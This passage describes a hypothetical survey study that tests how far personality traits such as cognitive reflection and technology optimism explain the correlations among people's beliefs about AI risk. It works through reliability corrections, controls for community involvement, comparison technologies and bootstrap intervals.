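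### Measuring the traits and the cruxes

In week 1, participants take form A of the measures of cognitive reflection, need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking, openness and technology optimism. In week 3 they take form B, which has different puzzles and differently worded statements. Both sessions look like a general study of personality and problem solving. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) also used trait scores from before the forecasting began, and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. The invented study therefore includes a short intelligence test.

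The questions about AI come in week 9. They vary in format, and a high answer is optimistic on three cruxes and pessimistic on the other three.

| Crux | Question or statement | Format | High answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When will AI surpass people at nearly all intellectual work? | Year | Optimistic |
| Goals | "Advanced AIs will be tools without goals of their own" | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Optimistic |
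| Alignment | How likely is such an AI to pursue something its makers didn't intend? | Percentage | Pessimistic |
| Off switch | "Some advanced AIs will be impossible to turn off" | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Pessimistic |
| Government response | Of 100 dangerous AI systems, how many would governments stop in time? | Number | Optimistic |
| AI research | How many years of progress could AI make in one year by improving itself? | Number of years | Pessimistic |

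The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey on a question similar to the last crux: whether AI will speed up its own development. Before the analysis, the researchers reverse the scoring of the three optimistic items so that a high score always means pessimism.

All the questions except the one on timing ask respondents to assume that AI surpasses people by 2040. Otherwise a person's view on timing would affect their other answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

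A question about AI's benefits would not work as a reversed question about its dangers, because a person can expect both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Many of these experts could also have expected rapid progress to bring a greater risk of catastrophe.

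Participants answer the comparison questions just before the cruxes. Four are about how much harm will come from gene-edited crops, large dams, food additives and attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Two more are about whether charities should spend most of their money abroad and whether most people prefer tea to coffee.

LEAP's question about a catastrophe from any cause would be a poor comparison because it would overlap severely with the cruxes. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe to AI.

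The AI session stays open for only ten days because news can change answers. LEAP's survey on catastrophes closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. If the survey had still been open, this could easily have changed some people's answers about government restrictions.

### Predictions written in advance

The researchers combine the five traits into one score. They take the weights from a pilot study of 500 other people, because weights fitted to the main sample would overstate how much the traits explain.

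They also mark five of the 15 pairs of cruxes as logically linked. Three of these pair goals, alignment and the off switch with one another. The other two pair timing with AI research and timing with government response, the latter because fast progress leaves governments less time.

| Explanation | Share accounted for, after correcting for noise | Linked and unlinked pairs | Comparison technologies |
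|---|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | Above 75% | Correlate about equally | Composite predicts them about as well as the cruxes |
| Belief-to-belief inference | Below 15% | Linked pairs correlate much more strongly | No prediction |
| Shared community | Falls by more than half after controlling for involvement | Correlate about equally | Composite predicts them poorly |

These cutoffs are judgments, and the share could exceed 15% if people infer other beliefs from a trait-driven one. Writing the cutoffs down beforehand still prevents the researchers from deciding afterwards that their favorite explanation predicted whatever they found. A share between 15% and 75% would suggest a mixture or leave the question open.

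### The first result

The cruxes correlate at 0.40 on average, and the composite correlates at 0.35 with each. The traits therefore account for 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12 of the 0.40, or 31%. That is more than one would expect from most real surveys of personality and AI attitudes.

Composite scores from forms A and B correlate at 0.60, so their average has a reliability of 0.75. Correcting for the remaining noise raises the amount the composite explains to 0.16, or 41% of the correlation between cruxes. Among people with the same true composite score, the cruxes would still correlate at about 0.28.

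The linked pairs, such as expecting AI to resist shutdown and expecting it to have goals of its own, correlate at 0.56. The unlinked pairs, such as expecting AI to resist shutdown and expecting governments to react too slowly, correlate at 0.32. The trait composite accounts for 0.16 of each correlation, which is 29% for linked pairs and 51% for unlinked ones.

The correlations may be stronger among linked pairs because people infer one belief from the other, or because a community teaches those beliefs together. The varied formats make similar wording a less likely explanation.

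### Controlling for community membership

After the cruxes, participants answer five questions about their involvement in groups that discuss AI risk, such as how often they read the groups' newsletters or attend meetings. The researchers can't use LEAP's record of ties to effective altruism instead, even among the experts, because it counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having ties. Controlling for it would remove part of the belief cluster itself.

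In the public sample, involvement correlates at 0.30 with each crux and at 0.20 with the composite. After the researchers control for involvement and correct for noise, the composite accounts for 0.12 of the original correlation (30%), down from 0.16 (41%). This drop is much smaller than the community explanation predicted.

The better estimate of the traits' total contribution is 41% if involvement is a mediator between the traits and the cruxes, and 30% if it is a confounder. The researchers can't determine which it is from this study, so they report both estimates.

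### Removing questions that overlap with AI

Three technology optimism items are about the future, including the one on opportunities for the next generation, so the researchers rescore the scale without them.

The composite's correlation with each crux falls from 0.35 to 0.31, and its reliability falls to 0.72 because the scale is shorter. The corrected amount is now 0.31 × 0.31 ÷ 0.72 = 0.13, or 33%.

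Dropping the three items doesn't depend on what causes what, unlike adjusting for involvement. The items partly measured opinions about AI, so 33% replaces 41%. Also controlling for involvement, which correlates at 0.18 with the shorter composite, lowers the share to 24%.

| Analysis, corrected for noise | Amount accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original composite | 0.16 | 41% |
| Original composite, controlling for involvement | 0.12 | 30% |
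| Without overlapping items | 0.13 | 33% |
| Without overlapping items, controlling for involvement | 0.10 | 24% |

### Repeating the analysis on other beliefs

The shorter composite correlates with pessimism about all four comparison technologies, but less strongly than with the cruxes.

| Comparison belief | Correlation with the composite |
|---|---|
| Reflecting sunlight will cause serious harm | 0.24 |
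| Gene-edited crops will cause serious harm | 0.16 |
| Large dams will cause serious harm | 0.11 |
| Food additives will cause serious harm | 0.09 |
| Charities should spend most of their money abroad | 0.03 |
| Most people prefer tea to coffee | 0.01 |

The last two results suggest that the composite isn't really a measure of effective altruism or of how people use rating scales.

The composite's correlation with the four technologies averages 0.15, about half its correlation with the cruxes. If the traits affected opinions about AI only that strongly, they would account for 0.15 × 0.15 ÷ 0.72 = 0.03 of the 0.40, or 8%. The rest of the 33% comes from something that ties the composite more closely to AI than to dams or food.

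People's beliefs about AI may have changed their general outlook. Or temperament may matter most for technologies nobody has experience with, which would fit the higher figure for reflecting sunlight. The researchers can therefore say that the composite predicts pessimism about more than AI, but not that one equally general disposition explains the full 33%.

They also pair each crux with each of the four technologies. These pairs correlate at only 0.08 on average, and the traits account for 0.06 of that (0.31 × 0.15 ÷ 0.72), or about 80%. Traits therefore explain most of the weak connection between fear of AI and fear of other technologies, but the much stronger correlations among the AI beliefs must have additional sources.

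### How sample size affects the share

The researchers calculate intervals by bootstrapping. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resample people, keeping each person's trait scores and crux answers together, and recalculate both the reliability and the share.

This table shows roughly what the intervals for the original composite would be in samples of 300 and 2,000 people.

| Estimate | 300 people | 2,000 people |
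|---|---|---|
| Observed share, one pair of cruxes (31%) | 19% to 46% | 26% to 36% |
| Observed share, average of 15 pairs (31%) | 21% to 42% | 27% to 35% |
| Corrected share, average of 15 pairs (41%) | 28% to 56% | 36% to 46% |

The intervals are about 2.6 times as wide with 300 people, because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Averaging over 15 pairs narrows them less than averaging 15 independent estimates would, because every pair uses the same people and the same trait scores.

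A sample of 300 would be enough to reject both the 15% and the 75% cutoffs, but not to tell whether traits account for more than half of the correlation. With 2,000 people, the researchers can rule out that traits account for more than half, if the reliability estimate is sound.

When comparing two versions of the analysis, such as the composite with and without the overlapping items, the researchers should bootstrap the difference between the shares. Both versions use the same respondents, so much of the sampling error cancels out.

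Among the 300 experts, the cruxes correlate with each other at 0.50, and the original composite correlates with each crux at 0.20. The observed share is 8% (interval about 3% to 16%). Range restriction could explain part of this drop. If the experts' composite scores vary 60% as much as the public's, that alone would lower the composite's correlation with each crux from 0.35 to 0.22.

But it would also lower the correlation between the cruxes from 0.40 to 0.35, whereas the experts' correlation is higher than the public's. Before any correction for noise, the remaining correlation is 0.48 among the experts and 0.32 among the public. Something other than these traits makes the experts' beliefs more strongly correlated, perhaps inference or professional communities. The researchers report the experts separately because an average of the two samples would describe neither group.

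For the public, they use the composite without the overlapping items. The corrected share is 33% (interval 28% to 39%), or 24% (19% to 29%) after controlling for involvement. They could justifiably write, "Among about 2,000 American adults, five traits that we measured at least six weeks before asking about AI accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the average correlation among six beliefs about AI risk, after correction for measurement error. Our data do not show whether the traits influence the beliefs or what produces the rest of the correlation."
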